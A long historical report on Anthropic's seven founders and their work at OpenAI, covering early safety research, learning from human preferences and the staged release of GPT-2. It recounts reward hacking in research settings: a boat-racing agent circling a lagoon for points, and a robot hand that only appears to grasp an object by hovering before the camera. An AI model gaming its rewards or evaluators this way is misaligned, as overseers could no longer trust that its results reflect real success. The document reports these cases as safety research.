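# The founding team of Anthropic and their prior roles at OpenAI

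## OpenAI before the split and the people who left it

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models. Seven people founded it in January 2021, soon after leaving OpenAI, an older laboratory in the same city: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. At OpenAI they had led much of the research, safety and policy work. They listed Anthropic on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

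Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists seven people as the only initial members of the Founder LLC, namely Dario and Daniela Amodei and "our five other co-founders". A company files this document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. The Founder LLC holds one special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), an article on the listing from a Chinese business site, names all seven. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, who also came from OpenAI, is not in the group, although Anthropic still considers "cofounder" a fair word for him. Others followed during 2021, including Amanda Askell, a philosopher from OpenAI's policy team.

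### A nonprofit with expensive tastes

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated aim was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would benefit everyone. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk. The other founders included Greg Brockman, an engineer from the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher from Google. None of Anthropic's seven founders was in this original group.

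OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion, but by 2021 it had received about $133 million, according to its tax filings. In 2016 it spent $7 million on its first 52 employees, or roughly $135,000 each, less than a good AI researcher could earn at Google. Computing was the bigger problem. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, a quarter of its functional expenses. Its rival DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, spent $442 million in total that year. In the summer of 2018, OpenAI rented 128,000 ordinary processors and 256 graphics processors from Google for several weeks to train a program to play the video game Dota 2.

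A charity cannot sell shares to pay for this, so in 2019, the year after Musk left the board, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The new arm could also give its staff a stake, as competing companies did. The nonprofit kept legal control. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial interest in the new arm, and those who did could not take part in certain votes where their interests conflicted. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

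OpenAI (2020) described the API it opened after releasing its GPT-3 model in May 2020 as its first commercial product. The API let other companies' programs send text to a model running on OpenAI's machines and get text back. The founders of Anthropic therefore spent nearly all their time at OpenAI while it was a research laboratory with nothing to sell, and only their last months there after it had paying customers.

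### Who ran the place

From 2019 Altman was chief executive, Brockman was chairman and chief technology officer, and Sutskever was chief scientist. All three sat on the nonprofit's board. Dario Amodei ranked just below them as vice president of research, and OpenAI credited him and Sutskever with setting its research direction. He had a lot of influence over what the laboratory worked on, but none of Anthropic's seven founders sat on the board, so they had no vote on the laboratory's future.

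When OpenAI created its profit-making arm, it had about 100 staff, divided into three areas. The capabilities teams tried to make AI systems do more, and worked on language, robotics and games. The safety teams tried to make the systems do what people wanted. The policy team, under Jack Clark, dealt with governments, possible misuse and the question of how much to publish. Chris Olah's interpretability group was a small research team with a safety purpose, and it studied what trained networks were computing. Other staff handled hiring, management and organisation, and Daniela Amodei rose through those roles.

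People from these groups worked together. The paper that introduced GPT-3 has 31 authors, including Clark and Askell from policy, two physicists (Kaplan and McCandlish), and the engineers who built the model. There seems to have been some separation at the top, though. When Dario Amodei left, OpenAI put research, product and partnerships under one senior vice president, Mira Murati, and said the change would integrate research, product and safety more closely, so the three had presumably been further apart before.

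### What they were working on

Most of the people in this report worked on language models or in related areas. A language model is a neural network that learns a single task, predicting what comes next in a text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris".

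During training, a program compares each of the model's predictions with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.69 if the probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The program then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the process on more text. The finished model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

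The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that training takes. A rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out the corrections. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens of text, that gives

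*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so *C* is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or a little over 3 × 10²³ operations. A machine that performs a million billion operations per second would need ten years for that. Several of Anthropic's founders thought the way forward was to make *N* and *D* larger, and anyone who thought so also had to consider how to pay for the machines.

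AI safety research is harder to define, because people use the phrase for several kinds of work. Its core aim is to make AI systems behave as their makers and users intend, and to notice when they do not. This takes separate effort because the penalty in the training procedure above measures only whether a piece of text is likely. A model that has learned from the internet will continue an insult as readily as a recipe, since people write both. One remedy, which OpenAI's safety researchers helped to develop, is to show people pairs of a system's outputs, ask which is better, and train the system on their choices. Another line of work, interpretability, studies how a system reaches its answers, on the theory that seeing this makes the system easier to trust. Both were motivated by a larger worry that a far more capable system with slightly wrong goals could do great damage before anyone corrected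 it.

### What the record consists of

OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020 in a statement that gives little detail about who did what. The company gave his title, credited him with work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and mentioned "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" who were going with him, without naming them. Companies tend to be gracious in farewell notices, so the statement is more reliable for his title and the date than for the reasons for the departure.

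Anthropic's share filing, by contrast, is good evidence of who holds which office and which votes in 2026, because a company that misleads investors in such a document can end up in court. It is a much less natural source for what somebody did at a different company six years earlier.

Scientific papers are better for that because their author lists are dated, cannot be quietly revised later, and often show who did which part. Seven of the nine people in the table below are credited on the GPT-3 paper. The other two are Olah, whose group was working on image-recognition networks, and Daniela Amodei, who was a manager. Author lists rarely record management work, which makes it easy to underrate the people who did it. They also leave out job titles, though these would add little, because most researchers and engineers at OpenAI had the same one, "member of technical staff".

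The founders have filled some of the gaps in on-the-record interviews about their OpenAI years, but they gave most of these long afterwards, when they were also representing a successful company. Reporters who rely on unnamed insiders reveal more about the quarrels, but readers cannot tell how close those insiders were to the events or whether they held grudges.

There is also a lot of second-hand material. The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) is typical of the better kind. It credits CNN for its description of Dario Amodei and Forbes for the size of the founders' fortunes, so it adds little evidence for either. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the technology news site The Information, shows all seven co-founders leaving OpenAI in 2020. This is a convenient summary, but it doesn't replace individual departure dates. Profile sites are less reliable because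 they often copy from one another, so five sites that give the same job title may all rely on one source.

In the table, an asterisk means that the entry follows the commonly repeated account rather than a company document. "Disputed" means that sources conflict, and "blank" means that the usual account describes the person's work without giving a firm title.

| Person | Joined OpenAI | Team at OpenAI | Last title at OpenAI | First job at Anthropic |
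|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2016 | Safety*, then research as a whole | Vice president of research | Chief executive* |
| Daniela Amodei | 2018* | People management, then safety and policy* | Vice president of safety and policy* (disputed) | President* |
| Tom Brown | 2016*, with a later return (disputed) | Language models* | Blank | Engineering*; title blank |
| Jack Clark | 2016* | Policy* | Policy director* | Policy*; title blank |
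| Jared Kaplan | 2019* | Scaling research* | Consultant* | Research*; title disputed |
| Sam McCandlish | 2018* | Scaling research* | Research lead* | Chief science officer or chief technology officer* (disputed) |
| Chris Olah | 2018* | Interpretability* | Blank; he led the team* | Head of interpretability research* |
| Ben Mann | 2019* | Language models* | Blank | Blank |
| Amanda Askell | 2018* | Policy* | Research scientist* | Research*; title blank |

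Asterisks outnumber all the other marks in the table, and only Dario Amodei's row has much OpenAI documentation behind it. Even so, OpenAI's short statement on his departure gives two lengths for his stay. The announcement says he left after "nearly five years", while Altman thanks him for four and a half. Counting back from December 2020, the first figure suggests he started in early 2016 and the second in mid-2016. The table needs only the year, which is 2016 in both cases.

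The conflict over Daniela Amodei's title is more serious. The usual account makes her vice president of safety and policy, but Neuronfeed's *Sam McCandlish*, a page on a site of short biographies, lists her in a one-line entry as a former vice president of operations. The usual title is probably right, because it is specific and a profile writer might use "operations" to sum up the work of somebody who had managed people. Still, she did do that sort of work at OpenAI, so the entry may reflect an earlier role, or loosely describe one, rather than be a mistake.

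According to Neuronfeed, McCandlish was a research lead at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020 and has served as both chief science officer and chief technology officer at Anthropic since it began. The site also lists Kaplan as chief science officer. Most likely, McCandlish held that role first and Kaplan took it over later. But the profile doesn't date either of McCandlish's roles at Anthropic, so it is unclear which he held at the start, or what Kaplan's title was before he became chief science officer.

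The Week and many others describe the founders as seven former OpenAI employees, but "employee" is slightly wrong for Kaplan if he was a consultant, as he is commonly described. He was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University when he worked with OpenAI, and the GPT-3 paper lists both institutions beside his name. He had less to resign from than the others, and he had a university post to fall back on.

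## 2015–2017: Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and the first safety research

Dario Amodei, like Kaplan and McCandlish, trained as a physicist. For his doctorate at Princeton, which he finished in 2011, he applied models from statistical physics to networks of nerve cells and used electronics to measure the networks and test the models. He then studied cancer cells as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's medical school. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he told Robert Wiblin that he had studied the brain to understand intelligence. By the end of his postdoc, he said, AI had begun to work in a way it hadn't when he started his doctorate, and building parts of an intelligence seemed a better route than "the messiness of the brain".

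In November 2014 Amodei joined Baidu, the Chinese search company, where he was a lead author on Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system that came close to human accuracy on many tasks. He stayed about a year, then moved to Google Brain, Google's deep learning group.

Amodei's standard example of an unsafe system also came from speech recognition. A recogniser trained on 10,000 hours of American speech will transcribe Americans almost perfectly but do terribly on someone with a British or Indian accent, without any sign that something is wrong. Adding more accents to the training data will fix that case, but Amodei wanted general principles so that engineers would not have to discover each such failure separately. He thought very few people were looking for those principles. The AI safety community mostly discussed the goals and incentives of hypothetical machines in terms too abstract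 for him to act on. He thought most machine learning researchers took "AI safety" to mean a fear that machines would turn on their creators, and wanted nothing to do with it.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others published a research agenda called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a machine learning system. It then described five ways an accident can happen and suggested experiments for studying each.

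*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had two equal lead authors, Amodei and Chris Olah. Both worked at Google Brain, as did Dan Mané. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and John Schulman at OpenAI. The paper lists Paul Christiano at Berkeley, where he was a doctoral student, but Brockman had already welcomed him to OpenAI that May in *Team update*. OpenAI therefore had one or two of the six authors, depending on how one counts Christiano. OpenAI's post about the paper, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), by Christiano and Brockman, describes it as "led by Google Brain researchers". People often treat the paper as the start of OpenAI's safety work because Amodei moved there weeks later, and Olah followed in 2018 to lead the interpretability team.

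"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Its designers give it a reward, a number that goes up when it does well, and the robot learns whatever behaviour earns the most. Two of the paper's five problems arise when the designers choose the wrong reward. The first is negative side effects. If the designers reward only clean floors, the robot may knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it. The second is reward hacking, in which the robot finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its camera, or cover the mess with something it can't see through.

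The third problem, scalable oversight, comes up when the designers could recognise good behaviour but it isn't practical to check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object on the floor.

The other two problems can arise even when the reward is correct, because they come from how the robot learns. The first is safe exploration, which means trying things out without causing disasters. The robot can experiment with mopping strategies, but it shouldn't put a wet mop into an electrical socket. The second is distributional shift, where the robot meets conditions unlike those it trained in. Habits learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. Another example is Amodei's speech recogniser encountering unfamiliar accents.

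The paper is better at showing why obvious fixes fail than at supplying ones that work. To prevent side effects, designers could penalise a robot for any change to its surroundings, which would save them from having to list every vase in advance. But the robot would then also try to stop other people from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so that the penalty covers only the robot's own effects. This can fail when doing nothing is itself harmful, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops. The result also depends on how the designers measure change, since a spinning fan could count as constant or as changing all the time.

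Amodei soon saw a real case of reward hacking in a program he had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there collecting points instead of finishing the race. Amodei told Wiblin that the program had correctly solved the problem it was given, but that its designers had set the wrong problem.

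People who already cared about the subject received the paper warmly. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Krakovna (2016) called it a milestone. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, highly recommended it and disclosed that four of the authors were its friends and technical advisors. This praise came from allies, so it doesn't show that the wider field was persuaded. The problems were mostly old, as OpenAI conceded at the time, but the paper added a way of working on them with existing systems. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Olah contrasted this with earlier discussion, most of which he called "very hypothetical and speculative".

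The approach depends on failures in weak systems resembling those in powerful ones closely enough for the same remedies to work. Amodei told Wiblin that future systems might differ so much that the work would turn out to be ordinary machine learning with no bearing on safety. He accepted that risk because he trusted research with experimental feedback far more than long chains of argument without it.

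### A safety team of two

Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016, according to an account he gave a year later. Other dates fit this, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* still listed him at Google Brain in June. OpenAI welcomed him in a staff notice that also introduced Jack Clark, and Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a log of the laboratory's posts on the Hacker News forum, lists a team update on 16 August. A July start also means that Altman's figure of four and a half years was the accurate one in the farewell announcement.

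Amodei said he joined OpenAI because it had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside current AI research. Later profiles often say he led its safety team from the start, which is roughly true but makes the role sound grander than it was. OpenAI's notice gave him no title, and Wiblin introduced him in July 2017 as a research scientist. The first firm evidence of a team-lead title is TWIML AI's November 2017 podcast *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei*, which presents him as "Team Lead for Safety Research". In the July interview, Amodei said the team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person, whom he didn't name, due in a few weeks. He later put the number doing technical safety work at three or four, out of about 55 staff, in the same interview.

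Christiano was well suited to the work, having won prizes at a leading conference in theoretical computer science and written a great deal about AI safety on his blog. OpenAI's *Team update*, a staff notice from January 2017, lists him among former interns who had joined full-time. He left OpenAI at around the same time as Anthropic's founders but did not join their company, and the OpenAI Foundation has since appointed him to its board. The January 2017 notice also lists Alex Ray, an engineer who had built radio encryption systems for small satellites, as a new arrival. Ray, Amodei and Christiano later signed a post on the safety team's work, so Ray was probably on the team or close to it.

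Besides his technical safety work, Amodei recruited for the team and thought about how rival laboratories might cooperate with one another and with policymakers. He also worked on Universe, OpenAI's software for training AI programs on thousands of browser games, which is where the boat race came from. He hoped to train a program on one racing game and study how it went wrong in another, as an easy test of distributional shift. Universe disappointed him because each program played through a remote-desktop connection, reading the pixels on the screen, and the many copies fell out of step with one another, which made learning hard. By mid-2017 OpenAI was scaling the project back.

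His colleagues were supportive, but many doubted that anyone could do useful safety work yet. Some considered his projects ordinary machine learning. He needed a result that would count as good research on its own terms and also make systems easier to control.

### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Paul Christiano of OpenAI published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. They trained programs on people's choices between pairs of short video clips.

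The starting point is reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, tries actions and gradually repeats those that bring more reward. In chess, a few lines of code can tell who has won. For a task like cleaning a table or holding a conversation, nobody knows how to write the reward down, although most people can recognise a good performance. The method uses that ability to recognise, in a loop of four steps:

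1. The agent acts, at first at random, and the software records what it does.
2. The software shows a person two clips, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them, in which case the software discards the pair.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each moment of behaviour a number, such that the clips people prefer have higher totals.
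4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with those numbers as its reward. Its behaviour changes, which supplies new clips for step 2.

In practice, the steps run at the same time. The agent does a lot of training between human answers because the model, rather than a person, supplies its reward.

To learn from choices, the reward model needs a rule that turns its numbers into a prediction of what a person will choose. Let *R*₁ be the total predicted reward over the first clip and *R*₂ the total over the second. Then

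P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)),

where exp(*R*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *R*. Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, and the formula gives 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Totals of 12 and 11 give the same answer, because only the difference counts. With a difference of 3 the prediction rises to 95%. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

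Training then uses the same logarithmic penalty as language model training. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip. If they choose the second, it is 1.31, and the training program adjusts the model to bring the two totals closer together or reverse their order.

People also press the wrong button, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random. This changes the 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or about 71%, and limits every prediction to at most 95%. They also trained several reward models, usually three, on different samples of the answers and averaged them. The software asked about the pairs on which these models disagreed most, but in some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

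For most experiments, the researchers used tasks that already had a score and hid it from the agent, so that they could compare the result with ordinary reinforcement learning. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task were enough to come close to its performance. On one task, training on people's choices worked better than training on those of an automatic judge that always chose the clip with the higher true score. The people had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

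Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved on most of the seven games but often fell short of agents trained on the score. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent beat the standard method, which rarely passed a car by chance and so had little to learn from, whereas the human judges rewarded any progress towards passing one. Every result with human judges comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of three or five, so the result for any one game could be luck, though the overall pattern across fifteen tasks is more reliable.

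In the best-remembered experiment, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. They answered 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. Amodei told Wiblin from memory that this took a few hundred answers and about half an hour, but DeepMind (2017) also gives a figure of around 900. A backflip has no built-in score, so the evidence is a video that the researchers judged, though a backflip is easy to recognise. The OpenAI team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the resulting flip as much less elegant. The same method taught another simulated robot to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, and the Enduro agent to keep level with other cars, instead of passing them, with about 1,300.

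Human feedback cost little enough to make the method practical. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in an Atari experiment.

Two failures are more informative about safety than the successes. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had seen only early, clumsy play and could not usefully assess later play, so people have to keep judging as the agent improves. In the other failure, a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI solved that case by adding lines to the picture to help the judges see depth.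 The general difficulty remains, because an agent trained on human approval learns to do what looks right to the judge. The method replaces the problem of writing down a goal with the problem of judging behaviour, which is often easier but gets harder as the behaviour becomes more complicated.

The paper doesn't list each author's contributions. Christiano comes first, the usual place for whoever did most of the work, and Amodei last, where a senior researcher often appears, although the order may be partly diplomatic because two laboratories were involved. In July 2017 Amodei called it a paper "that Paul and I wrote". Christiano was most likely the main author, and Amodei probably shaped the project as his closest partner and as the person building the team. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work and acknowledge that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as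 papers from 2012 and 2014. They made that approach work with large neural networks and on much harder tasks. Jack Clark was among those who read drafts.

Researchers later called the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became a standard way to train chat assistants. Amodei, who had been running a small team, became research director in 2018 and later vice president of research.

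### Tom Brown arrives, leaves and comes back

Brown came to the preferences paper from a less academic background. The Org's *Tom Brown*, a profile page, lists a master's degree in engineering from MIT that combined computer science with brain and cognitive sciences. He built early versions of the core server at MoPub, a mobile advertising company. He then co-founded and was chief technology officer of Grouper, which used Facebook data to match two groups of three friends for drinks. The Lightcone's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), a podcast, introduces him as a self-taught engineer who once got a B-minus in linear algebra. Since he has an MIT engineering degree, "self-taught" must refer to machine learning.

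OpenAI announced Tom Brown's arrival in the January 2017 notice, without saying what he would work on. He was not in the August 2016 notice, so he probably started between the two, which fits the usual date of 2016. The preprint of the preferences paper lists a private e-mail address for him and no employer. In about early July 2017, Amodei mentioned "Tom Brown here", which may mean that Brown was still at OpenAI, or only that he belonged to OpenAI's half of the project. The version for a conference that December lists him at Google Brain, with a footnote explaining that he had done the work at OpenAI. He therefore moved in the middle or second half of 2017, after a first stay at OpenAI of a year or so at most.

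At Google Brain, Brown worked with Ian Goodfellow's group on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network gets them wrong. For example, changing a few pixels might make an image classifier mistake one object for another. The group designed such attacks and defences against them. Amodei considered this safety research and wanted more of it, so Brown's work stayed close to the subject after he changed employers.

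Brown probably returned to OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, but the exact date is unclear. The Org lists both jobs without years and describes the one at Google in the present tense. He must have been back well before the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, because he led the engineering of the model.

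## 2016–2020: Jack Clark, Daniela Amodei and the management of policy and safety

At OpenAI, Jack Clark and Daniela Amodei took on work that the early safety papers did not cover: talking to governments, deciding how much to publish, and hiring and managing researchers. Neither had joined as an engineer or scientist. In Stanford eCorner's *'Helpful, Honest, Harmless' AI* (2024), a recorded talk to students, Daniela Amodei described Anthropic's policy director as its only other non-technical co-founder.

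### From the newsroom to Congress

Clark worked as a technology journalist for about eight years. *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company* (Roush, 2016) traces his career from freelance work and ZDNet to The Register, where he covered data systems and cloud computing for 19 months. He moved to Bloomberg in August 2014 to write about Oracle, Dell and similar companies, and later covered Google and AI. His biography at CSET, Georgetown University's security and technology research centre, calls him the world's only neural network reporter in those years, a claim that can't be checked and may well be Clark's own joke.

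OpenAI announced on 16 August 2016 that Jack Clark was joining as strategy and communications director. According to Business Insider's *A Bloomberg tech journalist is leaving*, he planned to study machine learning before he started. The article also quoted OpenAI's description of the job, which included policy from the beginning, along with community outreach, communications and strategy.

By April 2018 his job had changed, although he kept the same title. A biography from the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) describes him as focusing on AI policy and strategy. He was helping to run the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in AI, and had joined a think tank's task force on AI and national security. He also wrote Import AI, a weekly newsletter about new research, which then had more than ten thousand readers. The newsletter was his own, and he continued it at Anthropic. ITU's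 *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a more recent biography from the United Nations telecommunications agency, puts its readership above 100,000.

The House published that biography because Clark was testifying to one of its subcommittees on 18 April 2018. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he asked for more funded doctoral places in AI and better government measurement of the technology. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 700 reports for the government before it closed in 1995.

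Clark's other subject was what researchers should publish. OpenAI had just helped to write a report on malicious uses of AI, with examples such as turning cleaning robots into bomb carriers. Clark argued that traditional controls don't suit software that spreads easily and runs on ordinary computers. He said developers should look at their own work as an attacker would, and hesitate to release anything very easy to misuse. He attached the new OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, an expectation it acted on ten months later.

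Clark was policy director by June 2019, when he gave that title in testimony to two more House committees. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) told the House science committee on 26 June that the computing power behind leading AI systems had grown 300,000-fold in six years, whereas the usual improvement in computer chips would have produced a 12-fold increase. He expected the systems' weaknesses to grow with computing power unless people designed better algorithms and better ways of governing the organisations that built them. As an example of a weakness, he cited Dario Amodei's boat-racing program, which in his account also set its boat on fire while collecting points. He wanted the government to fund something like a weather forecasting service for AI, and the national standards agency to develop tests for bias in systems already on sale.

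### Daniela Amodei's titles

Daniela Amodei graduated from the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2009 with a degree in English literature, then worked in global health and later in politics. The Org's *Daniela Amodei* reports that she recruited more than 80 volunteers and made 11,000 calls to voters for a 2012 congressional campaign. After a short time in a congressional office, she joined Stripe in 2013, when the payments company had about 40 people. She managed recruiting and later led risk operations. According to The Org, she led three teams at Stripe totaling 26 people.

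Daniela Amodei moved from Stripe to OpenAI in 2018. Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, had also come from Stripe. Fortune's *Daniela Amodei* lists her first as engineering manager and vice president of people, and then as head of safety and policy. The host at Stanford eCorner said she had managed the people and research engineering teams before she became vice president of safety and policy. The Org lists the same posts but not their order.

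"People" here means personnel. The engineering job was a less obvious fit for someone with a literature degree. Speaking at Stanford, Daniela Amodei recalled managing "the language team or interpretability", almost certainly at OpenAI, though she didn't name the company in that sentence. She said that when two strong technical people disagreed, she told them to talk until they had worked it out, because she was not the right person to judge. In an interview that McDowell (2026) introduced for Stanford's business school, she said that all five of the other co-founders had reported to her or to Dario at OpenAI, and most of them to both. That makes her role in the founding group larger than a reader would infer from the author lists of scientific papers.

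The date of her move to safety and policy is less certain. The usual account is that she managed the team behind GPT-2 before the move. This fits the model's February 2019 announcement, which credits her as an author (with her first name misspelled) alongside Dario and Clark. The policy team's later report on the model does not list her as an author. She probably took over safety and policy in 2019 or 2020, and Clark would then have reported to her.

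Neuronfeed, Mythos and TeamDay's *Daniela Amodei* all say she was vice president of operations at OpenAI. Mythos adds that she oversaw business, finance and people there, but it is a poor authority on her career because it also wrongly gives her a degree from Yale. The title is most likely a mistake. By her own account, she managed researchers at OpenAI. She had led risk operations at Stripe and now runs the business side of Anthropic, so a hurried writer could easily have assumed that she did similar work in between.

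Fortune calls Daniela Amodei a senior vice president of safety and policy, while the other sources call her a vice president. OpenAI gave Murati the senior title when Dario Amodei left, so a late promotion for Daniela is possible. Without a second source for the senior title, "vice president" is safer.

### Holding back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-2 and would not release it. The training data came from 8 million web pages, which OpenAI found through links that users of the discussion site Reddit had rated well. Given the opening of a text, the model could continue it for a page or more. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its continuations were reasonable, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

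OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained why the laboratory was withholding the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It published a much smaller version and a technical paper.

Clark explained the decision to the press and to Congress. BetaNews' *Fake news* repeats his remark to MIT Technology Review that the team had quickly found it could generate "malicious-esque content". In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, his testimony to the House intelligence committee on 13 June, Clark (2019) acknowledged how little evidence the team had. They had noticed that a prompt in the style of a news story made the model more likely to write a fake one, which worried them. They did not know how to gather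 systematic evidence about the threat, or how to weigh it against the model's value to other scientists. They chose caution, partly to start a discussion among researchers about what to publish. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

The full model came out nine months later, after three smaller ones:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
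|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of a report on the release, a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Updated report, a stronger detector |

Articles from the time often give the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, because OpenAI first published those figures and later corrected them.

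OpenAI seems to have worked out its staged release along the way, although it later described the approach as planned from the start. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review dates the staged approach to May and calls it a revised stance, and OpenAI presented it as new in its own update that month.

In the same update, OpenAI introduced partnerships, in which it shared the larger models privately with outside researchers. Under the standard agreement, a partner had to report on its work every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Researchers at Cornell studied whether people believed the model's text, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model. The universities of Oregon and Texas worked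 on bias and detection.

### What the nine months turned up

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reported the results of the policy team's best-known project. The paper lists its authors in order of contribution: Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage, Clark, and then Amanda Askell from Clark's team. Although Clark was in charge of policy, Solaiman and Brundage did more of the work on the project.

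The team looked for misuse by watching websites and anonymous forums where people had organised hate and disinformation campaigns before. They saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was doing it or writing the code for it. The team thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the talk, which had declined by mid-May. They found that the people involved understood little about machine learning.

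This method detects only attackers who talk in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The public also had only the smaller versions until November, so the quiet on the forums was weak evidence about the largest version, which OpenAI had considered the most dangerous.

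The Middlebury researchers tested what extremists could do with GPT-2. They collected white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings and further trained a copy of the model on each collection. They had each copy generate roughly 50 passages that began "The greatest danger facing the world today is", and checked whether software could group the passages by ideology. The software largely succeeded, because each copy had picked up the vocabulary of its sources. The white supremacist copy once produced an attack on Christianity, apparently because it had been trained on a manifesto that set out such arguments to refute them. An existing detector of machine-written text did much worse on these passages than on ordinary GPT-2 output. Extremists could therefore have used the model for propaganda, although the policy team had found none doing so.

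Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain studied whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. In early tests, they had the model continue a real New York Times article 20 times and picked the three or four most readable attempts. Readers judged the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger models was around 75%, statistically similar to the result for real Times articles. In August, OpenAI cited a comparison with a wider gap, in which 72% of one group found the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. In all of these tests, a person had discarded the bad attempts, which a propagandist could also do, but not when producing text in bulk.

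Kreps and McCain removed that step in a second survey, dated October 2019, so nobody selected the stories. A program stripped out stray advertisements and similar clutter. For each of the three larger models, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, on scales from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and subtracted 2 to get a score from 1 to 10.

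| Model size | Mean credibility (1–10) | Average rating per question (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 2.97 |

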